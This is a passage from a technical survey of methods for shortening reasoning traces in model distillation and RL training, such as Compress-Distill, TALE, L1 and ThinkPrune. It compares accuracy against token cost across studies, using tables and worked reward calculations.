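However, the shortest correct attempt may be a lucky guess. Suppose one attempt in ten at a multiple-choice question is a bare guess among four options. Only 2.5% of all attempts are then correct guesses, but the chance of finding at least one among 20 attempts is

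$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 0.40$$

If a guess is always shorter than real reasoning, a guess would become the training example for 40% of such questions. Xu and colleagues chose medium-length attempts partly to avoid trivially short traces. Selection also removes every problem the model never solves, so the student trains on fewer of the hard problems that need long reasoning.

### Teaching both lengths

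All of these methods except C3oT give the student one trace per problem. A mix of lengths preserves examples of long reasoning, as in the one-to-four mix that Li, Yue and colleagues used for small students. C3oT also trains on both lengths, and the prompt determines which one the student uses. In *AutoL2S* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), the student selects the length itself.

The researchers took the long traces from R1 and the short ones from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an ordinary mathematics model. Qwen made four or eight attempts at each of about 17,000 questions, and the researchers treated a question as easy if Qwen got it right. The training text for an easy question contains a special marker, the long trace, the short trace and the answer, in that order. For other questions, it contains only the long trace and the answer.

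At inference, the student's first token determines how long it reasons. If that token marks the question as easy, the software replaces it with the marker that opens a short trace, and the student writes a short trace instead of a long one. Otherwise, it reasons at length.

The table compares students trained this way with students of the same size trained only on long R1 traces. The averages cover MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K and a set of olympiad problems.

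| Student | Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Long traces | 63.8 | 6,019 | 82.4 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AutoL2S, 4 attempts | 63.8 | 3,639 | 78.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Long traces | 51.6 | 8,931 | 63.6 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | AutoL2S, 4 attempts | 51.2 | 5,217 | 63.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | AutoL2S, 8 attempts | 49.7 | 4,890 | 63.6 | 25.3 |

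The larger student used 40% fewer tokens at the same average accuracy, but it lost almost four points on MATH-500 and gained five on GPQA. For the smaller student, increasing the number of attempts from four to eight saved only a few more tokens and lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points. More attempts give the ordinary model more chances to solve each question, so harder questions are also labeled "easy". The smaller student scored 25.3% on GPQA, about what random guessing would give.

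The label also reflects which problems a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters can solve briefly, and a general student with 3 billion may not be able to solve the same problems briefly. During training, the short trace always follows a long one that has already worked out the answer, but in use the student has to write the short trace without the long one. This difference may explain part of the larger student's loss on MATH-500.

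## What shortened traces save and what they cost in accuracy

Each method for shortening traces comes with its own data, students and tests, so the reported savings are hard to compare. Two studies from 2026 each tested several kinds of shortened trace under the same conditions, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether a student trained on shortened traces writes less.

### Rewriting 283,000 traces

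Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, had two teachers answer about 345,000 questions and kept the correct traces, roughly 283,000 from Qwen3.5-397B and 282,000 from gpt-oss-120B. Two ordinary models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Ministral-3-14B-Instruct, then each shortened every trace. Llama cut the Qwen traces from an average of about 7,100 characters to 1,008, a compression ratio of 0.14, and Ministral cut them to a ratio of 0.09. The gpt-oss traces were shorter originally, and their ratios were 0.21 with Llama and 0.15 with Ministral.

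The researchers trained four students on the full traces, on each set of rewritten traces, or on answers alone. They used both LoRA and full fine-tuning for most students, which made 48 runs. For seven more runs, they simply cut off the Qwen teacher's traces at the length of Ministral's version. The table gives percentage accuracy over all test questions for the Qwen teacher's fully fine-tuned students, with the average response length in tokens in brackets.

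| Student | Full traces | Llama's rewrites | Ministral's rewrites | Cut traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2 (2,813) | 48.1 (2,097) | 50.0 (179) | 48.7 (278) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 (2,622) | 66.5 (232) | 65.2 (166) | 59.6 (184) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 (1,814) | 83.4 (223) | 81.7 (232) | 83.0 (370) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 (2,261) | 76.9 (323) | 75.4 (468) | 76.9 (319) |

Full traces gave the highest accuracy for every student, with either teacher and either training method. The rewrites cut training tokens to 12–30% of the original number and made training 2.0 to 7.6 times faster. Typical chains of thought became 3 to 19 times shorter. The students closely matched the length of their training traces. After training on Llama's rewrites of the Qwen traces, every student's reasoning had a median length of 1,004 to 1,085 characters.

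The smallest student was the exception on average length. With full fine-tuning on Llama's rewrites, it failed to stop before the 8,192-token limit in 23% of its responses, while the rest averaged 267 tokens. The LoRA version of the same student almost always stopped.

The token limit also makes the accuracy loss from shortening look smaller than it is, because students trained on full traces reach the limit more often. For Qwen3.5-9B, a higher limit could have added at most 0.9 points, since only 0.9% of its full-trace responses reached it. Llama-3.1-8B reached the limit in 6.1% of responses, and it scored lower on mathematics with full traces (67.1%) than with Llama's rewrites (70.2%). The full traces from gpt-oss are shorter and mostly avoided the problem. The same student scored 81.2% on mathematics with those traces and 70.9% with Llama's rewrites of them.

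Mistakes in the rewriting probably explain little of the accuracy loss, since gpt-oss-120B judged about 98% of the rewrites faithful to the Qwen teacher's originals. The researchers conclude that most of the loss comes from removing deliberation that the student would otherwise have learned from. Among the three larger students of the Qwen teacher, the loss was greatest on medical questions, at 4.7 to 8.5 points. The researchers suggest that medical traces contain many facts and little repetition, so deleting each word lowers accuracy more.

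Changing the teacher shortened responses without this loss of accuracy. The fully fine-tuned students wrote about half as much after training on full gpt-oss traces as after training on full Qwen traces. Qwen3.5-9B still scored 86.6%, using an average of 924 tokens, and the other three students gained 2.9 to 4.5 points. The share of responses that hit the token limit fell by about as much, so these gains may not reflect better reasoning. Yang, Lai and colleagues had found gpt-oss a poor teacher with 5,000 problems, but these students trained on more than fifty times as many traces.

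### Correct answers per 1,000 tokens

Griot and colleagues combine accuracy and length in a single figure:

$$\text{correct answers per 1,000 tokens} = 1000 \times \frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{average tokens per response}}$$

For the fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, full traces from the Qwen teacher give 1000 × 0.866 / 1,814 = 0.48 correct answers per 1,000 tokens. Llama's rewrites give 1000 × 0.834 / 223 = 3.74, almost eight times as many.

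This average doesn't show how many tokens the last few correct answers require. On 1,000 questions, the full-trace student writes about 1,814,000 tokens and gets 866 right. The student trained on Llama's rewrites writes 223,000 tokens and gets 834 right. The 32 additional correct answers take 1,591,000 more tokens, or about 50,000 each, whereas the student trained on rewrites averages 267 tokens per correct answer. Whether the extra answers are worth it depends on how serious a mistake would be. A user could also use the saved tokens for eight short attempts and a majority vote, but the study didn't test this.

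Counting correct answers per 1,000 tokens also favors very short responses. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with LoRA on answers alone, wrote two tokens per response and was right 59.0% of the time, which gives 293 correct answers per 1,000 tokens. The same student was more accurate when trained on full traces (65.7%). A few very long responses can also lower the score considerably. Ministral's rewrites produced the shortest typical reasoning in Qwen3.5-9B, but about 0.6% of the fully fine-tuned student's responses ran to the limit. These raised its average from 185 tokens to 232, so it scored lower than the student trained on Llama's longer rewrites.

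Rewriting the Qwen teacher's traces with Llama took 66.5 GPU hours. Training Qwen3.5-9B on the rewritten traces took 4.1 GPU hours instead of 26.7, so a developer would have to train three such students to save more compute than the rewriting used. Rewriting with Ministral took only 9.2 GPU hours, less than the training time saved on a single student. For a widely used model, the compute saved in use would soon exceed the compute spent on either rewrite.

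*Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost of rewriting traces by shortening each recurring phrase once and reusing the shortened version wherever the phrase appears with other names or numbers. Compared with rewriting every trace separately, this lowered the cost by a median of 91% and accuracy by a median of 1.2 points. On MATH-500, the hardest of the study's mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 69.0% to 65.4%, while the 14-billion-parameter model improved by one point.

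### Cut traces and answers without traces

For the two strongest students, cutting the Qwen teacher's traces seems to give almost as high an overall accuracy as rewriting them, but the mathematics scores are very different. The table gives these scores for the fully fine-tuned students.

| Student | Full traces | Llama's rewrites | Ministral's rewrites | Cut traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
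| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 64.1 | 49.9 | 52.6 | 12.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 70.2 | 68.1 | 37.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.4 | 92.1 | 89.5 | 61.5 | 36.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 94.6 | 88.6 | 87.8 | 45.3 | – |

Every student scored at least 28 points lower on mathematics when trained on cut traces than when trained on either kind of rewrite. This gap is hard to see in the overall averages because fewer than one in seven test questions are on mathematics. On many of the others, a student can choose the right option using knowledge it already has, even if its reasoning is incomplete.

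In *Distilling the Essence*, students kept most of their accuracy after training on the first half of each example, which usually contains most of the work. Griot and colleagues cut traces to roughly a tenth of their length, which often leaves little more than the start of an attempt, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Training a student on traces that break off partway can leave it less accurate than training it on no traces at all. Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.7% overall after LoRA training on cut traces and 59.0% after training on answers alone. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern in students that carry out tasks on websites. They completed 41.5% of the tasks after training with full reasoning and 33.6% after training with none. When the researchers cut each block of reasoning, success fell to 31.0% with a limit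 of 500 characters and 26.8% with a limit of 250. They suspect that the students learned to break off in the middle of a thought.

Training on answers alone was the least reliable option in *Compress-Distill*. After full fine-tuning, both Qwen students hit the token limit in 99.9% of responses, while Llama-3.1-8B wrote two tokens and scored 18.1% overall. LoRA was more stable, and Qwen3.5-9B reached 78.1% overall with it, but only 31.9% on mathematics. The failure therefore comes partly from not learning when to stop and partly from the missing reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that base models may need a different training setup to learn to answer directly.

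Training loss does not indicate which shortened traces produce more accurate students. In every configuration, students trained on cut traces had a lower final loss than those trained on Ministral's rewrites, but they were usually less accurate. The opening of a trace is evidently easy to predict, whether or not it leads to an answer.

### Which content to keep

*Compress-Distill* compares whole rewrites, so it can't show which parts of a trace matter. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separately varied what they removed, how far they restructured the rest and how strongly they compressed the trace. They used LoRA to train their main student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on either 5,000 short solutions from the NaturalReasoning dataset or LIMO, a smaller set of long traces.

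For deletion, they ranked whole steps or single words by three rules. One was LLMLingua-2, the importance model that TokenSkip uses. The other two, entropy and surprise, measure how predictable the text is to a language model. The table shows the student's average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 after training on short solutions. With nothing removed, it scored 67.1%. (The main results table in the study appears to have its step and token headings swapped; the assignment here follows the study's other tables and its text.)

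| What the researchers deleted | 90% kept | 70% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, by LLMLingua-2 | 65.2 | 61.7 | 50.1 |
| Steps, by entropy | 63.7 | 58.3 | 46.5 |
| Steps, by surprise | 64.0 | 58.5 | 45.0 |
| Words, by LLMLingua-2 | 64.6 | 59.4 | 49.0 |
| Words, by entropy | 64.6 | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| Words, by surprise | 63.2 | 42.2 | 33.3 |
| Words, by surprise, sparing mathematical symbols | 67.5 | 63.2 | 60.8 |

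The choice of rule mattered little when the researchers deleted steps but a lot when they deleted words. At a target of 30% deletion, the entropy and surprise rules removed 30% of numbers, operators and logical connectives, while LLMLingua-2 removed 15% and deleted common words such as "the" more often. Keeping the symbols raised accuracy with the surprise rule from 33.3% to 60.8% at the strongest setting. It probably also left the traces somewhat longer, so the symbols themselves may not account for all of the gain.

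The damage is visible in what the students write. One problem asks for the sum of the two limits on $x$ given by −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8. The limits are −1 and 5, so the answer is 4. The student trained on traces pruned on the basis of surprise left out the minus sign, writing "2(x1)", then found an upper limit of 8 and answered 7.

Lyu and colleagues explain the results for steps by saying that all three rules preserve the same backbone of essential steps. Their figures don't support this. They measured the overlap between two rules as the number of steps both keep divided by the number that at least one keeps. If two rules each keep a random share $k$ of the steps, the expected overlap is

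$$J = \frac{k^2}{2k - k^2} = \frac{k}{2-k}$$

which is 0.82, 0.54 and 0.33 when $k$ is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. LLMLingua-2 and entropy had overlaps of 0.75, 0.53 and 0.36, about what two random selections would give. A better explanation is that many different selections of steps serve the student about equally well. This also fits Li, Xi and colleagues' finding that R1's traces can lose a random tenth of their steps without much harm.

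In another test, the researchers varied how many reflective steps, such as those that begin with "wait", the rules deleted from the long traces. Average mathematics accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points. They conclude that the redundancy is spread throughout a long trace rather than concentrated in its reflective steps.

### How far to restructure and compress

Lyu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite solutions with four prompts. The mildest allowed it only to remove redundant words. The second let it delete, shorten or merge steps, and the third required it to keep the key information. The last required it to discard the original structure and write a new solution in a fixed template. The table shows how much of the short solutions matched the originals word for word under each prompt, and the resulting accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The general questions come from GPQA Diamond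 and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge.

| Rewriting | Copied text (median) | Mathematics, 90% target | Mathematics, 50% target | General, 90% target | General, 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.1 | 67.1 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| Remove redundant words | 64% | 66.9 | 68.1 | 39.8 | 38.2 |
| Edit steps | 23% | 59.0 | 58.8 | 42.2 | 40.6 |
| Keep key information | 12% | 61.8 | 58.0 | 43.0 | 22.9 |
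| Replace with a template | 4% | – | 49.4 | – | 43.4 |

The comparison at the 50% target isn't quite fair, because Gemini kept 76% of the length under the mildest prompt but only about 60% under the next two. At the 90% target, all three kept 93% or 94%, yet editing steps still lowered accuracy on mathematics by 8 points, while removing redundant words hardly lowered it. Restructuring can therefore reduce a student's accuracy on mathematics even when it barely shortens the trace.

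In one example, the task was to add the values of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = −2, −1 and 0. The student trained on templates correctly identified the function as undefined at x = 2, but then labeled all three values undefined too. The student trained with the mildest rewriting calculated each value and got the right answer, 14/3.

On general questions, heavy rewriting often helped, and the template gave the best score at the 50% target. But the student scored only 22.9% when Gemini kept just the key information. The gains may also come partly from Gemini's own knowledge, because the template prompt includes an instruction to generate a better solution, not just a shorter one. The study doesn't report the student's score before training, so some scores above 35.4% may only mean that the training hurt accuracy less.

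The researchers describe a plateau in accuracy as compression increases, followed by a drop. They count a result as safe if the student keeps at least 90% of the accuracy it reaches with uncompressed traces, which for Llama on mathematics means scoring at least 60.4%. Llama stayed just above that threshold when LLMLingua-2 deleted 30% of the steps but fell far below it when half were deleted. Even within the plateau, accuracy fell by more than five points. The drop comes later for some students. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 2.0 of its 75.3 points when it trained on half the steps.

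The study found no clear drop in accuracy when long traces were shortened, and the researchers conclude that long traces tolerate stronger compression. Llama scored 27.1% on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 after training on full LIMO traces, and between 20.9% and 30.2% after training on shortened versions. But the scores do not fall steadily as compression gets stronger, and each comes from a single attempt per problem on tests that include two small competitions, so differences of a few points may be chance.

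### Shorter training traces and actual output length

After training on short solutions with half the steps deleted, Llama used 53% as many tokens on mathematics as it did after training on complete solutions, so the saving in training carried over almost exactly. Less of it carried over when the same rule was used to delete half the steps from long traces, which reduced responses to 72% of their full-trace length on mathematics and 86% on general questions. Across all the methods of deleting or rewriting steps in long traces, Llama's mathematics responses ranged from 60% to 131% of their length after training on the full traces, with the longest responses coming from a rewriting method that aimed to keep half of each trace.

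Lyu and colleagues conclude that students of long traces stay verbose even when their training examples are concise, whereas the students in *Compress-Distill* wrote almost exactly as briefly as their examples. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | *Compress-Distill* | *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* |
|---|---|---|
| Long training traces | About 283,000 per teacher | Fewer than 5,000 |
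| Length kept | 9% to 21% | 35% to 90% (targets) |
| Students | Mostly base models | Instruction-tuned models |
| Training | LoRA and full fine-tuning | LoRA |
| Mathematics tests | School arithmetic and multiple-choice algebra | Competition problems |

Several of these differences can't explain the conflict alone. In *Compress-Distill*, Qwen3.5-9B was trained with LoRA, and its responses still shrank from 1,827 tokens to 223. The gpt-oss-20B student was a reasoning model that already tended to reason at length, yet its responses shrank from 2,261 tokens to 323. Harder tests can't be the whole explanation either, because Lyu and colleagues used the same general questions after both kinds of training, and only the students trained on short solutions became much briefer on them.

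Differences in how much the traces were compressed explain part of the variation in savings. A student trained on traces half the original length can at best halve the length of its responses, while one trained on traces a seventh of the length can shorten them far more. But Llama's responses shrank by much less than half, even though its training traces were half the original length.

The amount of training is a more likely reason for that shortfall. LIMO has fewer examples than the set of short solutions, and the researchers trained on it with a fifth of the learning rate, though for one more pass. This may have been too little to change how much the student writes. Their smaller student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaged 537 tokens on general questions both after training on full short solutions and after training on full long traces. The long traces had apparently not made it more verbose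 on those questions, so there was no added length for shortened traces to remove. If this is right, the student is keeping its own usual length rather than a habit it picked up from the teacher.

However, more examples don't guarantee shorter responses. EPiC removed half the steps from 93,000 R1 traces, and its student's responses on MATH-500 became only 3% shorter. The form of the shortened trace also affects response length. In *Compress-Distill*, the fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B wrote a median of 148 tokens of reasoning after training on Ministral's rewrites and 316 after training on cut traces of the same length. Unlike the cut traces, the rewrites are complete arguments, so they show the student how to finish.

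A student trained on shortened traces may also still write long responses to unfamiliar questions. *Hint Tuning* (2026), a method that fine-tunes reasoning models on traces of varied length, shortened responses most on mathematics similar to its training data. It shortened them less on newer mathematics problems and hardly at all on programming and science, although accuracy held up. The compression ratio of the training traces therefore predicts running costs poorly, and a developer needs to measure the student's responses on the questions it will receive.

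### Harder problems

*Compress-Distill* gives its most precise measurements of the accuracy lost to shortening on problems where that loss is probably smallest. Its mathematics tests are GSM8K, a second set of arithmetic word problems, and a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, with no competition problems. It used GPQA Diamond, its hardest set of questions, only as a source of training traces. Rewriting removed the largest share of the reasoning from these traces. The Qwen teacher's originals averaged 18,734 characters, of which Llama kept 9% and Ministral 5%. None of the tests measures how these cuts affected accuracy.

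Difficulty matters because a test can only show a loss on questions the model might get right or wrong. When *To Think or Not to Think* used RL to make Qwen3-8B reason more briefly, accuracy changed mainly on questions the model solved some of the time. Shorter reasoning will therefore have little effect on a strong student's accuracy on school arithmetic or a weak student's accuracy on AIME.

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing measurements in *ChainPrune*. They sampled 16 attempts by R1's own students at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, merged equivalent steps and selected short correct paths. They then trained the same models to prefer these paths, using DPO combined with the SFT loss. The table compares the resulting 7-billion-parameter student with a baseline that used SFT alone. It shows percentage accuracy, with the average length of correct responses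 in brackets. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Test | Before | SFT alone | ChainPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8 (7,346) | 54.4 (6,296) | 58.3 (5,688) |
| AIME 2025 | 42.3 (6,892) | 39.8 (5,570) | 42.5 (5,351) |
| AMC 2023 | 90.5 (5,407) | 92.2 (3,824) | 91.3 (3,771) |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.3 (3,961) | 33.4 (3,494) | 35.0 (3,048) |

SFT alone cut trace length by 29% on AMC but only 14% and 19% on the two AIME exams, where accuracy also fell slightly. Preference training cut length by 23% and 22% on the AIME exams without lowering accuracy. The true savings may be smaller because these lengths, like those reported for R1-Compress, exclude wrong answers.

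These reductions are far smaller than the factors of 3 to 19 in *Compress-Distill*, though the starting points also differ. ChainPrune uses a model's own attempts to shorten its reasoning, and that model can already solve many competition problems, whereas a new student has to learn the reasoning and the short form together. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports failed attempts to teach concise reasoning by fine-tuning on compressed teacher traces, and suggests that the compression had removed steps that later steps depended on.

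*Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) found that longer reasoning chains and larger thinking budgets lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test that depends heavily on knowledge. The result is therefore closer to Lyu and colleagues' findings on general questions than to those on mathematics. None of these studies combines training a new student on hundreds of thousands of heavily rewritten traces with a competition mathematics test hard enough to show what the student has lost.

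## Training the student to a length budget

When developers edit a trace, they choose the exact text that the student learns from. They can instead set a *length budget*, a limit or target for the number of tokens, and let the model determine which parts of its reasoning to drop. They can apply the budget to the training data, to the reward in an RL stage, or when running the finished model.

### Searching for the smallest budget

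*Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts the budget in the prompt. Its method, TALE, tells a model to think step by step in fewer than, say, 50 tokens. When GPT-4o-mini added up the hours of someone's after-work activities over a week, it wrote 258 tokens without a budget, 86 with a budget of 50, and 157 with a budget of 10. A model tends to ignore a budget that it can't meet, and the researchers call the resulting rebound in length *token elasticity*.

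They search for a good budget for each training problem as follows:

1. The model solves the problem without a budget, and the length of its response is the starting point.
2. The search halves the budget and the model tries again.
3. The halving continues as long as the answer stays correct and each response is shorter than the last.
4. The response written under the best budget becomes the training text.

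The search assumes that a model that fails at one budget also fails at every smaller one, which was true of 91% of the sampled GSM8K problems. It also needs the correct answer, so it can prepare training data but can't choose budgets for new questions.

Han and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting text. On GSM8K, its responses shrank from 242 tokens to 140 and its accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.6%. On GSM8K-Zero, where each question already contains its answer, its responses shrank from 251 tokens to 78 and its accuracy rose from 65.0% to 78.4%. They didn't compare this with fine-tuning on the model's own solutions written without a budget, so the budget may not explain the gains in accuracy. They tested the trained model only on school arithmetic.

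Their prompting results suggest that a length budget reduces accuracy more on harder problems. When GPT-4o-mini estimated a budget for each question and kept to it, it used 76% fewer tokens on GSM8K and its accuracy rose three points. On college mathematics it used 62% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 78% to 70%.

R1's students barely respond to such prompts. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) reports that the 1.5-billion-parameter student wrote an average of 4,609 tokens on MATH-500 problems when asked to use fewer than 256, and 5,245 when the limit was 4,096. TALE's search would find few short traces in a student like this, which is one reason to use RL instead.

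### Rewards that depend on length

A needless recheck costs the model nothing under a reward for correctness alone, so Arora and Zanette add a penalty for length. A response of $L$ tokens earns

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation are computed over the lengths of the student's correct responses to the same problem. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, a correct answer of any length always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

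Suppose half of a student's correct answers to a problem are 2,000 tokens long and half are 6,000. The mean is 4,000 and the standard deviation is 2,000, so the lengths are one standard deviation below and above the mean. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a 2,000-token answer earns 1 − 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.946 and a 6,000-token answer earns 1 − 0.2 × 0.731 = 0.854.

The penalty's effect on training depends on the student's other attempts at the same problem. The method samples eight responses per problem and subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other seven. If one answer of each length is correct and the other six attempts are wrong, the shorter correct answer gets +0.82 and the longer one +0.72, so training makes both more likely. If all eight are correct, four of each length, the shorter answers get +0.05 and the longer ones −0.05, so training makes the longer answers less likely. The penalty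 therefore shortens reasoning mainly on problems that the student already solves reliably.

GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the case where all eight answers are correct, this gives advantages of +1 and −1 whatever the value of $\alpha$, so a tiny penalty affects the update as much as a large one. When Arora and Zanette tried this division, length and accuracy both dropped rapidly.

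Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They started from DeepScaleR, the 1.5-billion-parameter student with further RL, and added a request to each training problem to think for $n$ tokens, with $n$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The first version, L1-Exact, learns from the reward

$$R_{\text{exact}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,|n - L|$$

Further training with a second reward produces L1-Max, which treats $n$ as an upper limit:

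$$R_{\text{max}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\text{clip}\big(0.0003\,(n - L) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. The table shows these rewards for the two correct answers from the example, assuming the same coefficient of 0.0003 in both L1 formulas.

| Reward | 2,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 0.946 | 0.854 |
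| L1-Exact, 2,000 tokens requested | 1 | −0.2 |
| L1-Exact, 6,000 tokens requested | −0.2 | 1 |
| L1-Max, 2,000 tokens requested | 0.5 | 0 |

Under L1-Exact, a wrong answer of exactly the requested length gets a reward of 0, which is higher than the −0.2 for a correct answer that misses the target by 4,000 tokens. The 6,000-token cases only illustrate the formula, because Aggarwal and Welleck limited training to about 4,000 tokens. L1-Exact also encourages padding. If a student needs 2,000 tokens to solve a problem but is asked for 4,000, it gets only 0.4 for a correct answer that stops at 2,000. L1-Max removes that incentive.

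L1's responses on mathematics deviated from the requested length by about 3% on average. As a control, the researchers trained the same starting model with RL under the same 4,000-token limit but without a length reward. L1-Exact scored about 1% below this control, mostly because of AIME, and L1-Max matched it. All three models were trained under the 4,000-token limit, so the comparison doesn't show how the limit itself affected scores.

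Small budgets lower accuracy. L1-Max scored 78.3% on MATH with an average of 541 tokens, and 11.9% on AIME with an average of 858. GPT-4o does about as well at similar lengths, but DeepScaleR scores 88.5% on MATH-500 when it can use about 3,100 tokens. Naver later adopted both rewards for a much larger model, and *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) lists budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

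### What a length penalty costs on easy and hard problems

Arora and Zanette trained R1's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students for only 100 RL steps. The table gives percentage accuracy, with average token counts in brackets. The models in the $\alpha = 0$ row were trained with the same RL but without the penalty. Each RL result is an average over three training runs.

| Student | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
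|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 79.7 (705) | 83.3 (5,278) | 32.0 (15,476) |
| 1.5B | RL, α = 0 | 85.9 (1,108) | 84.0 (3,077) | 28.7 (11,083) |
| 1.5B | RL, α = 0.05 | 85.4 (766) | 83.5 (2,606) | 29.1 (9,196) |
| 1.5B | RL, α = 0.2 | 78.4 (300) | 79.0 (2,105) | 31.6 (9,459) |
| 1.5B | RL, α = 0.4 | 73.0 (149) | 74.9 (1,395) | 24.6 (6,945) |
| 7B | None | 92.0 (1,547) | 93.2 (4,086) | 56.3 (12,837) |
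| 7B | RL, α = 0 | 92.6 (1,271) | 92.7 (3,416) | 54.1 (11,800) |
| 7B | RL, α = 0.05 | 90.7 (746) | 91.2 (2,976) | 51.8 (11,328) |
| 7B | RL, α = 0.2 | 87.2 (263) | 89.1 (2,121) | 52.3 (9,410) |
| 7B | RL, α = 0.4 | 83.6 (133) | 84.4 (1,678) | 49.9 (8,798) |

The measured effect of the length penalty depends heavily on the baseline. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter student trained with $\alpha = 0.2$ used 57% fewer tokens than the untrained student and scored 1.3 points lower. But RL without a penalty raised the student's accuracy to 85.9%, so the penalty lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. On MATH-500, training with $\alpha = 0.2$ saved 60% of the tokens relative to the untrained student, but only 32% relative to the student given equal RL without the penalty.

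For the 7-billion-parameter student, $\alpha = 0.2$ saved 79% of the tokens on GSM8K, 38% on MATH-500 and 20% on AIME compared with equal RL. Its scores fell by 5.4, 3.6 and 1.8 points respectively, though the AIME loss is within the variation between runs. Easy problems accounted for most of the savings and also showed the clearest loss. With a weak penalty of $\alpha = 0.05$, the smaller student saved 31% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH-500 and lost only half a point on each.

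Responses became shorter on MATH-500 and AIME even without a length penalty. Arora and Zanette traced this to their RL software, which divided each response's loss by its length, the same flaw that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in GRPO. This division favored short responses because these students answer most training problems correctly. With the flaw fixed, the 7-billion-parameter student's responses no longer shrank on either benchmark.

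When asked for 1 + 1, the untrained 7-billion-parameter student wrote more than a page, going through apples, blocks, number lines, binary, Python, the Peano axioms, Roman numerals and Euclid before answering 2. After training with $\alpha = 0.4$, it named the two numbers, added them and stopped.

The penalty works less well on a model that hasn't yet learned to reason. Arora and Zanette applied it with $\alpha = 0.1$ to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on an arithmetic puzzle. With the penalty, the model took about 400 steps to reach its best score of 59.7%, while with ordinary RL it reached 67.5% in about 220. They tried only one setting, but the result supports teaching a student to reason first and shortening its responses afterwards.

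### A falling token limit

A hard limit can enforce a length budget without a penalty formula. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cut off each training response at a fixed number of tokens and rewarded it only if a correct answer appeared before that point. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the 2,000-token answer from the example gets a reward of 1 and the 6,000-token answer gets 0.

If the limit is too tight at the start, nearly every response receives no reward. The researchers therefore trained in rounds with limits of 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens. After each round, they continued from the version with the shortest responses whose accuracy on two older AIME exams was no more than a tenth below the original model's. The table gives percentage accuracy and average tokens before training and after the last round.

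| Model | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.9 (5,560) | 83.2 (1,938) | 29.4 (15,484) | 27.1 (5,631) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 88.5 (3,084) | 86.9 (1,881) | 40.3 (9,463) | 36.5 (5,301) |
| QwQ-32B | 95.1 (4,289) | 93.8 (2,162) | 78.8 (13,822) | 72.5 (7,631) |

R1's student used about 65% fewer tokens on both tests, and its average over four benchmarks rose slightly. The other two models lost accuracy on both tests. Unlike R1's student, they had already been through RL, so the student's gains from RL probably hid the accuracy it lost to the limit.

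DeepScaleR is the same student trained by RL with a much looser length limit. It averaged 65.7% over the four benchmarks, compared with 56.8% for R1's student before any RL and 57.4% after ThinkPrune. It wrote an average of 5,914 tokens, down from 10,355 before RL, so RL with the looser limit achieved about two thirds of ThinkPrune's reduction. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepScaleR trained on about 40,000 problems and ThinkPrune used 2,470.

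Models trained with a limit of 2,000 tokens still wrote more than 5,000 on AIME, where Hou and colleagues allowed up to 32,768. The models can therefore still reason at length on hard problems, but the training limit is a poor guide to what they cost to run.

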